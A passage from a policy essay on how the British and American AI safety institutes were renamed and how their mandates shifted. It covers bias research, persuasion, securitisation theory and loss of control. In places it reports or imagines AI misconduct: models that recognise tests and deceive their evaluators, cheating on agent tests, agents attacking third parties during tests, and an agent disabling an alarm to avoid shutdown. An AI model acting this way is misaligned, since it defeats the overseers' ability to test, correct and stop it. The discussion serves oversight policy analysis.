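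Trump's order defines Super Intelligence (SI) as whatever federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, so even a modest program that counted as AI counts as SI under the order. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people across most kinds of intellectual work. Federal officials who want to discuss superintelligence in that sense will now have to use another word or explain what they mean each time.

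Trump wrote that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined the term "artificial intelligence", and that the government's vocabulary should convey their promise. He did not repeat the earlier complaints about censorship and regulation. The Hindustan Times saw a more practical motive, which was to improve the technology's reputation while the public was angry about electricity prices and jobs. It cited a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. It is unclear why calling the technology "super intelligence" would reassure people who want stricter guardrails on it.

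The order also made "AI safety" an awkward phrase for federal agencies. Officials who follow it cannot use the phrase in new policy documents. They could write "SI safety", because Trump did not ban the word "safety", but hardly anybody outside the government recognises that phrase.

The new term spread quickly. NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, and NIST last modified it on 30 September, the day after the order. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic research, now describes itself in its *Super Intelligence* as a major funder of "SI research". NIST says on its membership page that the consortium will promote the development of super intelligence, although the group is still called the Artificial Intelligence Consortium.

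At NASA, top officials pressed staff to make the changes faster. In *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, Dinner (2026) used internal documents and recordings of meetings to describe how the order was reshaping the agency's communications and digital systems. Dinner also reported that some employees were concerned.

The Marine Corps followed on 23 October, telling its personnel to use the new term in official writing but leaving the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use unchanged. On 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). It also got a new logo and web address. Its head, Cameron Stanley, called the change "a clear signal" of the department's direction, but the office's existing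 programmes and dealings with industry continued as before, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* also reported.

### One mission list under two names

The centre got its third name that same autumn, evidently because of the order. By November, NIST's website listed the body Lutnick had called CAISI as CAISSI, with "innovation" now ahead of "standards". Further down the page, a news item about a Chinese model released that June still used the name CAISI.

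The two names make a convenient test of how much a name reveals about a mandate, because the government published a list of tasks under each. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, in the same order. These are all the differences in wording:

| Task | June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
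| Guidelines and voluntary standards | "AI systems"; "NIST Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST organizations" | "SI systems"; "NIST staff" |
| Voluntary agreements and tests | "AI developers"; "AI capabilities"; "CAISI" | "SI developers"; "SI capabilities"; "CAISSI" |
| Foreign systems and competition | "adversary AI systems"; "foreign AI systems"; "international AI competition" | "adversary SI systems"; "foreign SI systems"; "international SI competition" |
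| Vulnerabilities and foreign influence | "adversaries' AI systems" | "adversaries' SI systems" |
| Work with other agencies | No difference | No difference |
| American interests abroad | "NIST Information Technology Laboratory"; "international AI standards" | "NIST staff"; "international SI standards" |

"SI" replaces "AI" eight times, the centre's initials change once, and "NIST staff" twice replaces a reference to a particular laboratory. The last change may reflect a reorganisation within NIST, but it does not alter what the centre is supposed to do.

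CAISSI offered companies the same terms that CAISI had offered in the summer of 2025. Agreements were still voluntary, the tests were still unclassified, and the examples of demonstrable risks were still cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Since Trump had defined SI to mean the same thing as AI, CAISI and CAISSI had practically the same mandate.

So a government can rename an institute without changing its job, and a new name alone is weak evidence that anything else has changed. This weakens some of the alarm about the loss of "safety", and equally the claim that the new names liberated anybody. The first renaming, however, did come with a change in aims. In June 2025 Lutnick added work on foreign competition and left out the social harms that had been part of the institute's purpose in 2023. Those changes would have narrowed the institute's job even if it had still been called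 the AI Safety Institute.

The name could still affect the mandate later, depending on how Super Intelligence is defined. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems, and to advise whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most capable models, the centre's instruction to improve "the security of SI systems" would no longer cover ordinary ones, even if the list itself did not change.

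## The objection that "security" leaves out social harms

Critics objected to the new names for different reasons. In Britain, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the renamed institute would stop looking at bias. Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, worried about military uses of AI and did not mention bias. In the United States, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the government now cared more about speed than about preventing harm. The evidence is strongest for the objection about bias.

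### The institute's own test for bias

Birtwistle said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The government had promised that the institute would tackle a range of harms to people and society, and he could not tell whether the government still had a plan for them. His argument for ministers who cared mainly about growth was that further neglect might turn the public against AI, since biased systems had already caused scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Kyle wanted people to trust AI so that businesses would use it, and Birtwistle thought the government was undermining that aim.

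Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact was more concerned about training data. He said that if the government lost interest in what data goes into AI models, it risked leaving those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. But the companies were already making those decisions, because the institute could only study a model and advise its developer. The public stood to lose that outside check on the results.

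A government spokesperson told UKTN (2025) that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute", and that the announcement simply made this explicit. This seems inconsistent with the institute's earlier work.

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, British officials presented a new test for bias they had developed. The AI Safety Institute described it the following February. The researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and had a language model play a friend who recommends a career. They tested whether the advice changed with the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose careers because bias would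 then have a measurable cost in lower earnings.

They also repeated an earlier study of image generators with a newer and wider range of models. The pictures had improved, but the stereotypes remained. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still drew mostly non-white faces.

Officials chose this work for an international summit, so they evidently thought it mattered. The spokesperson's claim would have been easier to defend with "no longer" instead of "never", because by February 2024 the institute was already planning to concentrate on other effects of AI on people. The institute may have been giving bias less priority for a year before Kyle's announcement.

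The careers test also shows why a public tester is useful. A teenager with less affluent parents sees only a suggestion to become a historian, which is sensible advice for somebody who likes history. Nobody could find the bias by reading that one conversation. A researcher has to run the model many times, changing one detail, and compare the answers. A company can do this with its own model, but it can also keep the results to itself.

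### What became of the work on bias

Kyle had told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The Challenge was a small grant competition that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched in 2023 with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, and with support from the data protection and equality regulators. It gave out a little over £465,000, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). That is less than 1% of the AI Security Institute's current annual budget. DSIT's *AI Fairness Innovation Challenge winners announced* lists four winning projects, in higher education, healthcare, finance and recruitment, each eligible for up to £130,000.

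The Challenge seems to have been over by the end of 2025. The department published its findings on 3 December. A week earlier, in a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) had said "we ran" the Challenge and named no successor. Kyle had therefore moved work on bias from an institute with a growing budget to a programme that apparently ended within the year.

This looks like a missed opportunity because the department found that organisations have practical difficulties with the demographic data they need to detect bias in their systems. The institute's careers test had avoided this problem by using imaginary teenagers. This method cannot show whether a particular bank has treated its customers fairly, but it works well for testing a general-purpose model that thousands of organisations are about to use.

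Kyle gave no budget for his other example, AI assurance, so it is harder to track. Helping a company choose and use a product responsibly is valuable, but it is a different job from testing an unreleased model.

Ministers have since relied mostly on existing law. An MP asked Narayan what he thought of requiring AI developers to disclose any biases they discovered. He replied that data protection, competition and equality law already applied to AI, and that the government was supporting regulators to identify and address bias. He also said that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, but described its purpose as reducing risks to national security. He did not say whether developers should have to disclose bias.

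The regulators have broad formal powers. Their representatives told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, that the equality regulator covers both the Human Rights Act and the Equality Act, and that the data protection regulator covers any organisation that processes personal data. But Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and none specialises in it. It also reports a need for more money and closer cooperation.

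Narayan appeared before the same committee on 25 February 2026 (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Onwurah asked him whether the government had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen "a single look" at the gaps across AI, but that the government had examined particular harms, and had found a gap in online safety and acted on it. Later in the session he mentioned a new fund to build regulators' expertise in AI.

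A year after the renaming, the AI minister's reply to Onwurah came closest to answering Birtwistle's question. The government had laws against discrimination, but he could not say whether they covered what AI systems do.

### Research on persuasion continues

The institute kept working on one social harm, the influence of AI on people's views. In the paper describing the careers test, the AI Safety Institute said it would pay particular attention to the psychological and "epistemic" effects of AI, meaning effects on what people believe and how they come to believe it. It put Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, in charge of research on societal impacts, with a team that included behavioural and social scientists. After the renaming, the institute's research agenda still covered this influence, and in November 2026 its website listed "human influence" as an example of its research.

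The work on persuasion survived and the work on bias did not, probably because persuasion is easy to connect with security, even though changing somebody's mind is not normally a crime or an attack. In 2024 the institute classed the ability to persuade or deceive people as a risk from autonomous systems, alongside a model's ability to copy itself. It treated disinformation as a form of misuse. In one experiment the researchers asked a language model to invent a user for a simulated social network. It produced a very convincing one, and a propagandist could have made thousands more with little time or effort.

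Unintentional misinformation is harder to classify as a security problem. If a chatbot mistakenly gives voters the wrong election date, the damage may be as bad as if somebody had lied to them, even though no propagandist is responsible. Researchers who study influence might well come across such errors, but they would have less reason to look for them in an institute that concentrates on hostile actors.

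### Military uses and superficial scrutiny

Khlaaf's concern was almost the opposite of Birtwistle's. She took the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier models for defence, and she thought these models were not secure enough for that. Hackers can exploit their weaknesses, and an enemy might be able to extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate, but feared that "under the banner of security" it would do so superficially and approve systems before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, like that used by engineers for equipment on which lives depend, kept separate from partnerships with industry.

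Her complaint, then, was that the institute might not take security seriously enough, and returning to the word "safety" would not have satisfied her.

The government could reply that she had misunderstood the partnership. As Kyle described it, the institute's scientists worked with the defence laboratory to find out what a hostile person could do with a model, which is different from approving a model for soldiers to use. The institute also does not declare any system safe, so it does not formally approve models.

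This reply addresses her suspicion but not her demand. A model may refuse to help with a chemical weapon and still be far too unreliable for a military headquarters, and Kyle's announcement did not give the institute the job of checking that reliability. Outsiders would also struggle to tell if the institute did the job badly. The AI Safety Institute kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and restricted what it published about national security. It had adopted those rules a year before the renaming, so the change to "security" cannot have caused them.

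### Whether the name shows a lower priority

Carvão and colleagues write that how people describe institutions reflects how they understand those institutions' purpose. In their view, the original American institute stood for reducing long-term risks and for public accountability, while its successor puts innovation and competition with other countries first. They accept that a security-based approach is well documented and measurable, but call it "potentially narrow" because a commitment to safety also covers harms that develop slowly or that nobody has learned to measure.

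The critics' best evidence concerns OpenAI. In March 2025 the company asked the White House to "reimagine" the institute as a single "front door" to the government. Three months later Lutnick made the renamed centre the industry's "primary point of contact". The two ideas are similar, but that does not prove he was following the company's advice.

Their evidence about public opinion is weaker. They analysed 10,068 comments that the government received while preparing its AI Action Plan. Close to 94% of the civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, whereas 41% of the submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development. People who write to the government about AI are not a representative sample of the public, and organisations founded to defend the public interest are likely to mention it. The comments were also about the plan as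 a whole, so they are not evidence that the public objected to a change of name.

Carvão (2025) had been milder a month earlier. The day after Lutnick's announcement, he wrote that it confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards while moving the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

Brad Carson, the president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the names mattered less than the institutes' work. *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, by MacKenzie, quotes him as saying of the British institute, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." He said safety and security go together, since people cannot be secure when AI is unsafe. According to his group, when the American institute changed its name in June, he welcomed the new centre's attention to vulnerabilities and testing and told lawmakers to make sure it had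 enough resources and authority.

Carson is right that money and legal powers are better measures of priority than a name. The American centre's second renaming also supports him, because it left the centre's list of tasks practically unchanged. But Narayan's evidence in February 2026 supports Carvão. When Onwurah asked him why the British institute had changed its name, he warned that his information was second-hand because the decision had come before his time. He said the government had wanted national security to be "front of mind" for the institute as its work increasingly turned that way. He was sure that the name had also affected its ability to recruit certain kinds of people. If so, ministers chose the name partly because they expected it to influence what the staff thought about and who joined them. This also fits poorly with Hogarth's claim that the institute had focused on security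 from the start.

Official research on AI bias continues in the United States, but for a different purpose. The Action Plan had recommended that NIST's consortium develop ways of measuring AI that would "promote the development of AI", according to FedScoop. The consortium still has task groups on "risks and impacts" and on bias, but the bias group is meant to help intelligence analysts. The same flaw in a model may give an analyst a slanted summary and cause a hiring program to rank a woman too low, so research meant for the analyst could also help the woman, though only by luck.

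The American institute lost less from its renaming, at least in practice, because Kelly had already left hiring and lending to other regulators in 2024, when "safety" was still in the institute's name.

### Crimes are in and other harms are out

The British institute's work still includes some harms to ordinary people. Kyle added fraud and child sexual abuse, which mostly hurt individuals and seldom threaten the state. Unlike bias, both are crimes. The institute seems to cover harms to individuals only when they are crimes and to leave the rest to others. According to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, the technology site The Register made the same point more bluntly, telling readers to "enjoy your biased, racist AI" but not to use it for terrorism or sex crimes.

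(The American centre is narrower still. Its examples of demonstrable risks do not include fraud or child abuse.)

There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Criminals change their methods when somebody blocks them, so researchers need help from the police and cannot publish everything they learn. Universities and charities can study bias in the open. Scientists who rely on the criminal law also avoid making political judgements, because Parliament has already decided that fraud is wrong.

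But Parliament has also decided that discrimination is wrong. The Equality Act defines unlawful discrimination, much as the criminal law defines fraud, and scientists can apply either definition without writing their own. Kyle's argument that scientists should not decide what counts as bias therefore does not explain why the institute kept fraud and dropped bias. And universities can study a model in the open only once they have access to it, usually after its release.

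The criminal misuse team could investigate the hiring program if a fraudster used it to write fake job offers, but the program's ranking of women below equally qualified men is a matter for equality law. Narayan told the committee that private employers are subject to that law, and his department holds that organisations using AI remain accountable for discriminatory results. A rejected applicant can therefore make a claim against the employer.

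To do so, she has to suspect that something is wrong, but she sees only one rejection and may not know that a program was involved. The employer may have bought the program from another company and not know how it works. Existing law still puts the responsibility on the employer, and regulators mostly check compliance after release. In January 2026 an MP asked what the government was doing to protect job applicants from discrimination by AI. *Recruitment* (Narayan, 2026), the government's answer, began with its commitment to "removing barriers to AI adoption" before turning to equality. The rule works badly on this test. The harm is unlawful and common enough to have been one of the Challenge's four subjects, and comparing the model's answers before release would be a good way to find it.

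A chatbot that makes a user's mental illness worse is a more mixed case. Suppose a man comes to believe his neighbours are poisoning him, and a chatbot agrees with him every night for a month. Nobody intends to hurt him and probably nobody has committed a crime, so the case falls outside the rule. That changes if the chatbot then encourages him to kill himself, because the government has made suicide and self-harm content a priority offence under the Online Safety Act. Platforms must look for such content and remove it without waiting for a complaint.

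Even then the Act might not apply. Narayan said that it covers search engines, regulated pornography services and services on which users communicate with each other. A chatbot that neither connects users nor searches the internet could fall outside it, and the government was seeking powers to close that gap. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Act, although Narayan said the AI Security Institute often speaks to Ofcom. The institute might also learn something about the man's case from its research on human influence. He therefore has a better chance of official attention than the job applicant, though the strongest legal duties begin only when his life is in danger.

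Both examples suggest that a harm is most likely to be strictly regulated once Parliament has created an offence for it. The government created one for AI tools that generate images of child abuse, and Narayan said that developers would face separate criminal liability for models able to produce such images. It would be difficult to create a similar offence for a program that discriminates without anyone having designed it to.

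### The call for a comprehensive AI bill

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had questioned Narayan, published *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The committee called for a law that would classify AI systems by how much harm they could do, whether or not the harm is a crime. Riskier systems would face stricter duties, and those with a high risk of violating human rights would need approval before use. The committee also wanted a single independent regulator with power to punish wrongdoing. It pointed out that the AI Security Institute has no statutory power and that developers work with it voluntarily.

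The proposals would especially help the job applicant. Both designers and employers would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, and organisations would have to tell people when they used AI in ways that could significantly affect them. The committee also considered social harms together with the dangers that worry security officials. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the committee's report discusses both discrimination and AI systems that ignore or override their instructions.

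Not everyone agreed that a new law was necessary. The data protection regulator told the committee that the privacy problems AI creates were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that one regulator could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. They also note that an act would take time to draft, so it could not deal with the immediate risks.

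The government's reply was due by 14 November. Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments, and that it has joined others in writing to the prime minister to complain.

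## Is loss of control a security problem?

The British institute clearly dropped bias from its agenda when it changed its name. Loss of control is harder to judge, because people who agree that it could be catastrophic disagree about whether governments should treat it as a security problem.

Some security officials already treat loss of control as a security problem. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, included it in his annual update on threats to the country on 16 October 2025, according to the House of Lords Library. He spoke of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might escape human oversight. The Independent quoted him as saying he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" but that it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential for harm. The newspaper also reported that British spies had begun to work on the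 problem. Lutnick had not mentioned loss of control when he announced the American centre's new job four months earlier.

### A threat without an enemy

Lin and colleagues say that a security problem in computing involves an asset worth protecting, a vulnerability, and an adversary who wants to exploit it. MI5 has started working on loss of control, which is an AI safety problem by Lin and colleagues' definitions because it has no obvious adversary.

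In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also describe loss of control without reference to an adversary. They treat it as a failure of human oversight with unintended consequences. They recommend emergency planning, which a government can do without deciding in advance who would be at fault.

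A defender of the security approach can answer that the model itself may be the adversary. Lin and colleagues include malicious insiders among the adversaries, and security staff have long experience with employees who misuse their access. A bank requires a second signature on large transfers without first finding out whether a clerk is dishonest. It also limits which accounts he can open, records what he does and can cancel his password within minutes. A company can take the same precautions with an AI agent, and they work whether the agent has a hidden goal or has misinterpreted its instructions.

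Security engineers also plan for the worst case, which suits this problem. If a model could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, even a thousand good results would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards. People used to clever attackers would suspect this sooner than people used to random faults.

But the comparison with a dishonest clerk has limits. A second signature helps because the second clerk is a different person, who probably isn't dishonest in the same way. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another, both may have the same flaw. Investigators who search for a traitor may also overlook an obedient employee with bad instructions. For example, an agent told to keep a website running at all costs might, without any attack taking place, follow that instruction by switching off the alarm that would have led an engineer to shut the site down.

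So the insider comparison is useful for designing precautions and less useful for deciding which failures to look for.

### Money, clearances and ministers

The practical case for calling loss of control a security problem is that governments spend money on security and listen to the people in charge of it. In November 2026, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argued in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that AI systems might soon automate AI research, which made superintelligence "an urgent question of national readiness". The think tank was adopting the administration's new term, "super intelligence", for its own AI programme. Hammond used the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts, which is much narrower than the definition in Trump's order and much closer to what worries people about loss of control.

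Some evidence suggests that security professionals are receptive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security experts, which found urgent concerns about catastrophic risks from AI and about governments' lack of readiness. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks, supported and partnered in the survey. Experts who already worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer. The survey shows that some security experts have these concerns, but it is a poor guide to how many do.

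Security clearances seem less useful for testing loss of control than for testing weapons risks. Testers checking whether a chatbot would help somebody make a nerve agent may need secret knowledge of which steps are difficult. But testing whether a model deceives its operators mostly requires access to the model, which a clearance does not provide.

Ministers' attention helps only if it is on the right problem. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that in October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The group would report directly to the president and his chief of staff, so it would have attention at the highest level. But its task was to make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and Trump had repeatedly called warnings about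 AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for raising concerns such as loss of control.

Supporters also argue that security work continues when governments change. When the American institute was renamed, Brad Carson attributed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission" to bipartisan support. His group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that NIST had begun evaluating advanced AI under the first Trump administration and that the president's new budget proposed to maintain funding for AI research.

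The British history is weak evidence for this argument, because Labour kept the institute under the name "safety" for seven months before renaming it. The American history is better evidence, because an administration that disliked "safety" kept an office that tested for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and might well have closed one that described its work differently. But those were the dangers Lutnick named, so security language may have saved the office without helping work on loss of control.

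### What happens when something becomes a security issue

Political scientists have a theory about the effects of this language. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in 1998 and called the process *securitisation*. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, explain the steps and apply them to the United States:

1. Somebody with authority, such as a minister or a general, says that a thing people value faces a threat to its survival. The thing might be a country, a way of life or humanity as a whole.
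2. The speaker says that the threat is urgent and calls for measures outside normal politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers.
3. An audience accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, the speaker can do things that people would otherwise have resisted.

The theory does not depend on whether the threat is real. People can accept a false alarm, and they can ignore a true one.

By this standard, Kyle hardly securitised AI. He described serious dangers, but he asked for no emergency powers, left the institute's tests voluntary and promised that they would not keep products off the market. Lutnick's case is stranger. Exceptional measures usually give the state more power over people, but he appealed to national security while promising innovators fewer limits.

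Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe a milder, risk-based form of securitisation that fits Kyle better. The speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions, such as safety margins and regular monitoring. In the threat-based form, the speaker instead identifies an enemy and demands urgent action. Both forms differ from ordinary politics, in which people weigh one good against another.

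The two researchers coded 25 American texts from government, scientific organisations and the press, and found the contrast clearest in two official documents. In Biden's 2023 order on AI, 20.32% of the coded passages concerned regulation and 1.60% concerned militarisation. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 3.34% concerned regulation and 10.67% concerned militarisation. The report referred to China 696 times.

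A national security commission will naturally write more about military matters than a president giving orders to the whole government, and 25 texts are a small sample. Still, the numbers support the modest conclusion that the office in charge of an issue affects how officials describe it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the risk-based approach because they think it is easier to sustain and leaves more room for cooperation. They also note that some useful rules require no mention of security. Biden's requirement that companies report their training and test results was similar to what regulators ask of drug makers and airlines.

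### Humanity or the nation

Much of the disagreement is about who needs protecting. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement described a threat to humanity, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call appeals on that scale *macrosecuritisation*. In their reading, "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a threat to the free world, particularly from rivals such as China.

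Both kinds of appeal can be sincere, but they lead to different policies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Sears (2023), who found that great powers tend to put their own power ahead of humanity's survival when national security dominates the discussion. He considered this the main reason earlier attempts to unite states against global dangers failed.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security turn choices that have several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions about national survival. Suppose a regulator wants three more months to check whether a new model deceives its testers. In ordinary politics, officials would weigh the drawbacks of the delay against the value of the information. But if they believe the country's survival depends on staying ahead of China, they see the delay itself as the danger and the people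 asking for it as irresponsible.

The American government describes AI development as a race. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House's official site for its policy, says "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." It promises "economic and security rewards" to whoever builds the largest ecosystem. Racing makes sense if the prize is a market or a military advantage, but it makes much less sense if the concern is loss of control, because a country gains nothing by being the first to build a system it cannot control.

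*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that some countries have put their own security ahead of the common good, through export controls and technological blockades, and that bilateral and regional deals have weakened cooperation among all countries. It calls for cooperation centred on the United Nations instead. The criticism may be a fair account of recent years, but the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, before either institute existed. So the institutes' new names can't have caused the rivalry, though they may make it harder to end.

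A government acting out of national self-interest can also make everyone safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears biological weapons and makes companies screen orders for dangerous DNA, which protects people abroad as well as its own citizens. Or a government might force AI companies to guard their models against Chinese spies, which would also keep the models from terrorists. They add that states first gave up their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons, and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention.

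They put loss of control in the same group because it would endanger each state individually as well as humanity. Even a selfish government would therefore have a reason to prevent it. If that government fears the AI more than it fears its rival, the security approach could bring money and urgency to the right problem. If it fears the rival more, it will probably build faster and check less. Judging by its website, the American government fears its rival more for now.

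Even rivals can share some research and withhold the rest. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Siddiqui, McGurk and colleagues, 2025) judges each area of research by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side a chance to do harm. Under this approach, security concerns can rule out cooperation in one area without ruling it out in all of them. But an official who has spent a career handling secrets is likely to consider more of the information sensitive than others would.

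The loss of the word "safety" may not explain poor cooperation, since it is unclear how much cooperation the word had produced. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025, and measured which terms tended to appear within 15 words of each other. "Safety" was most strongly associated with "health" in the European texts and with "robustness" in the American texts. In the Chinese texts, the corresponding word, *anquan*, which also means "security", was most strongly associated with "stability".

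Guo and Zhang conclude that cooperation fails because the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things. If so, dropping "safety" did less harm than critics fear. But word associations are only indirect evidence of what governments do, and the American texts included Biden's repealed order. A shared word may also still be useful, because officials who disagree about what "safety" means can at least meet to discuss it.

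### Five cases

The governments' own wording settles some questions that the theory leaves open. The table applies that wording to five cases. The British column is based mainly on Kyle's letter of February 2025, and the American column mainly on the centre's list of tasks. Where these don't cover a case, the table uses other official documents.

| Case | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals a model's weights | **Unclear.** The 2023 definition of AI security included theft, but the letter does not mention it | **In scope.** The centre must improve the security of AI systems and protect American AI from adversaries |
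| A terrorist seeks help with a pathogen | **In scope.** The letter names biological weapons | **In scope.** The list names biosecurity |
| A company's own agents attack a third party during a test | **In scope.** The letter covers cyber-attacks and risks from "the models themselves" | **Unclear** in the list, which names cybersecurity but not accidents. Later documents cover them |
| A model deceives its evaluators | **In scope.** The 2023 plan included tests for deception, and the letter keeps risks from models | **Unclear.** The list names covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems |
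| People gradually hand decisions to AI, with no attack | **Unclear.** The letter mentions the absence of people directing AI, but not voluntary handovers | **Out of scope.** The list contains nothing similar |

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is the plainest example of a security problem in computing, because anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model. Surprisingly, Kyle's letter suggests that the British institute would not be in charge of dealing with such a theft, though it would probably help. Kyle wrote about risks "posed by the technology", whereas theft is a risk *to* the technology, and he described the National Cyber Security Centre's authority as "including AI". NIST (2026) was more explicit about the American centre, listing "Protect U.S. AI from adversaries" among its areas of focus in a March 2026 presentation.

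The pathogen is easy for both governments, because it has a villain, a weapon and a victim.

Agents that attack outsiders during a test, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2026, fit the American list less neatly. The centre tests for the *ability* to carry out cyber-attacks, which agents that break into another company have shown. But nobody ordered the attack, and the list does not give the centre the job of investigating accidents. Other documents have begun to address such accidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation from NIST and the centre, quotes the administration's AI Action Plan on the need to limit damage to critical services "if systems fail". According to NIST, the centre has since published key practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. In the White House accord of September 2026, companies promised to work to ensure that their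 systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The word "unintended" is part of the engineers' definition of safety, so the accord brings that idea back into an American policy that avoids the word "safety".

The better a model is at deceiving people about what it can do, the harder its risks are to demonstrate, and the less the American phrase "demonstrable risks" seems to cover them. The centre's list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, which would exclude an American model that concealed its hacking ability. However, the U.S. Department of Commerce introduced the list in 2025 by promising to identify threats in systems developed "in the U.S. and abroad", and by November 2026 NIST was featuring research on cheating in tests of AI agents. The centre has to care about deception to some extent, because it can't trust its own results on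 cyber-attacks if the models are cheating on the tests.

Security officials are most likely to miss the gradual handover. A benefits office might let a model draft its decisions, then let it approve the simple ones and eventually all of them. After a few years, the staff who knew how to decide a claim would have left. Managers could still switch the model off in theory, but then nobody would get paid. This would involve no attacker, no deception and no single moment of failure. Kyle did warn of AI systems without "the checks and balances of people directing them", which could cover the benefits office if the institute read it broadly. But in the same letter, he left safe AI adoption to other parts of his department.

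Governments could treat a gradual loss of human control as a national security risk. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists "gradual human displacement in decision making due to excessive AI adoption" as a security risk, alongside loss of control to a rogue superintelligence. It also lists the economic and military decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly. A government that accepted that both excessive and slow adoption are risks would have to decide how much adoption was too much. On that question, the American centre has instructions only to encourage adoption, since another of the focus areas in NIST's March presentation was to support the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy".

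## What the renamed institutes did about loss of control

Both governments were vague about loss of control when they renamed their institutes, so the institutes' later work is better evidence of whether they kept working on it. The British institute published far more on the subject after February 2025 than before. The American centre worked on a few related problems, mostly for other reasons. In the summer of 2026, AI agents began breaking into real organisations, and by the end of September the White House was asking companies to monitor the "alignment" of their models.

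### The British research agenda

Britain's AI Security Institute was already interested in loss of control under its old name. In August 2024, according to its list of posts, it planned a series of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting) about loss of control and autonomy. Less than four weeks after the renaming, it warned in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that AI's abilities were quickly outgrowing the available protections.

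AISI set out its plans more fully on 6 May 2025 in *Our Research Agenda*. It called itself the world's largest government team working on "AI safety and security research", so the institute still used the word "safety" after ministers had removed it from its name. Three of its teams worked on loss of control.

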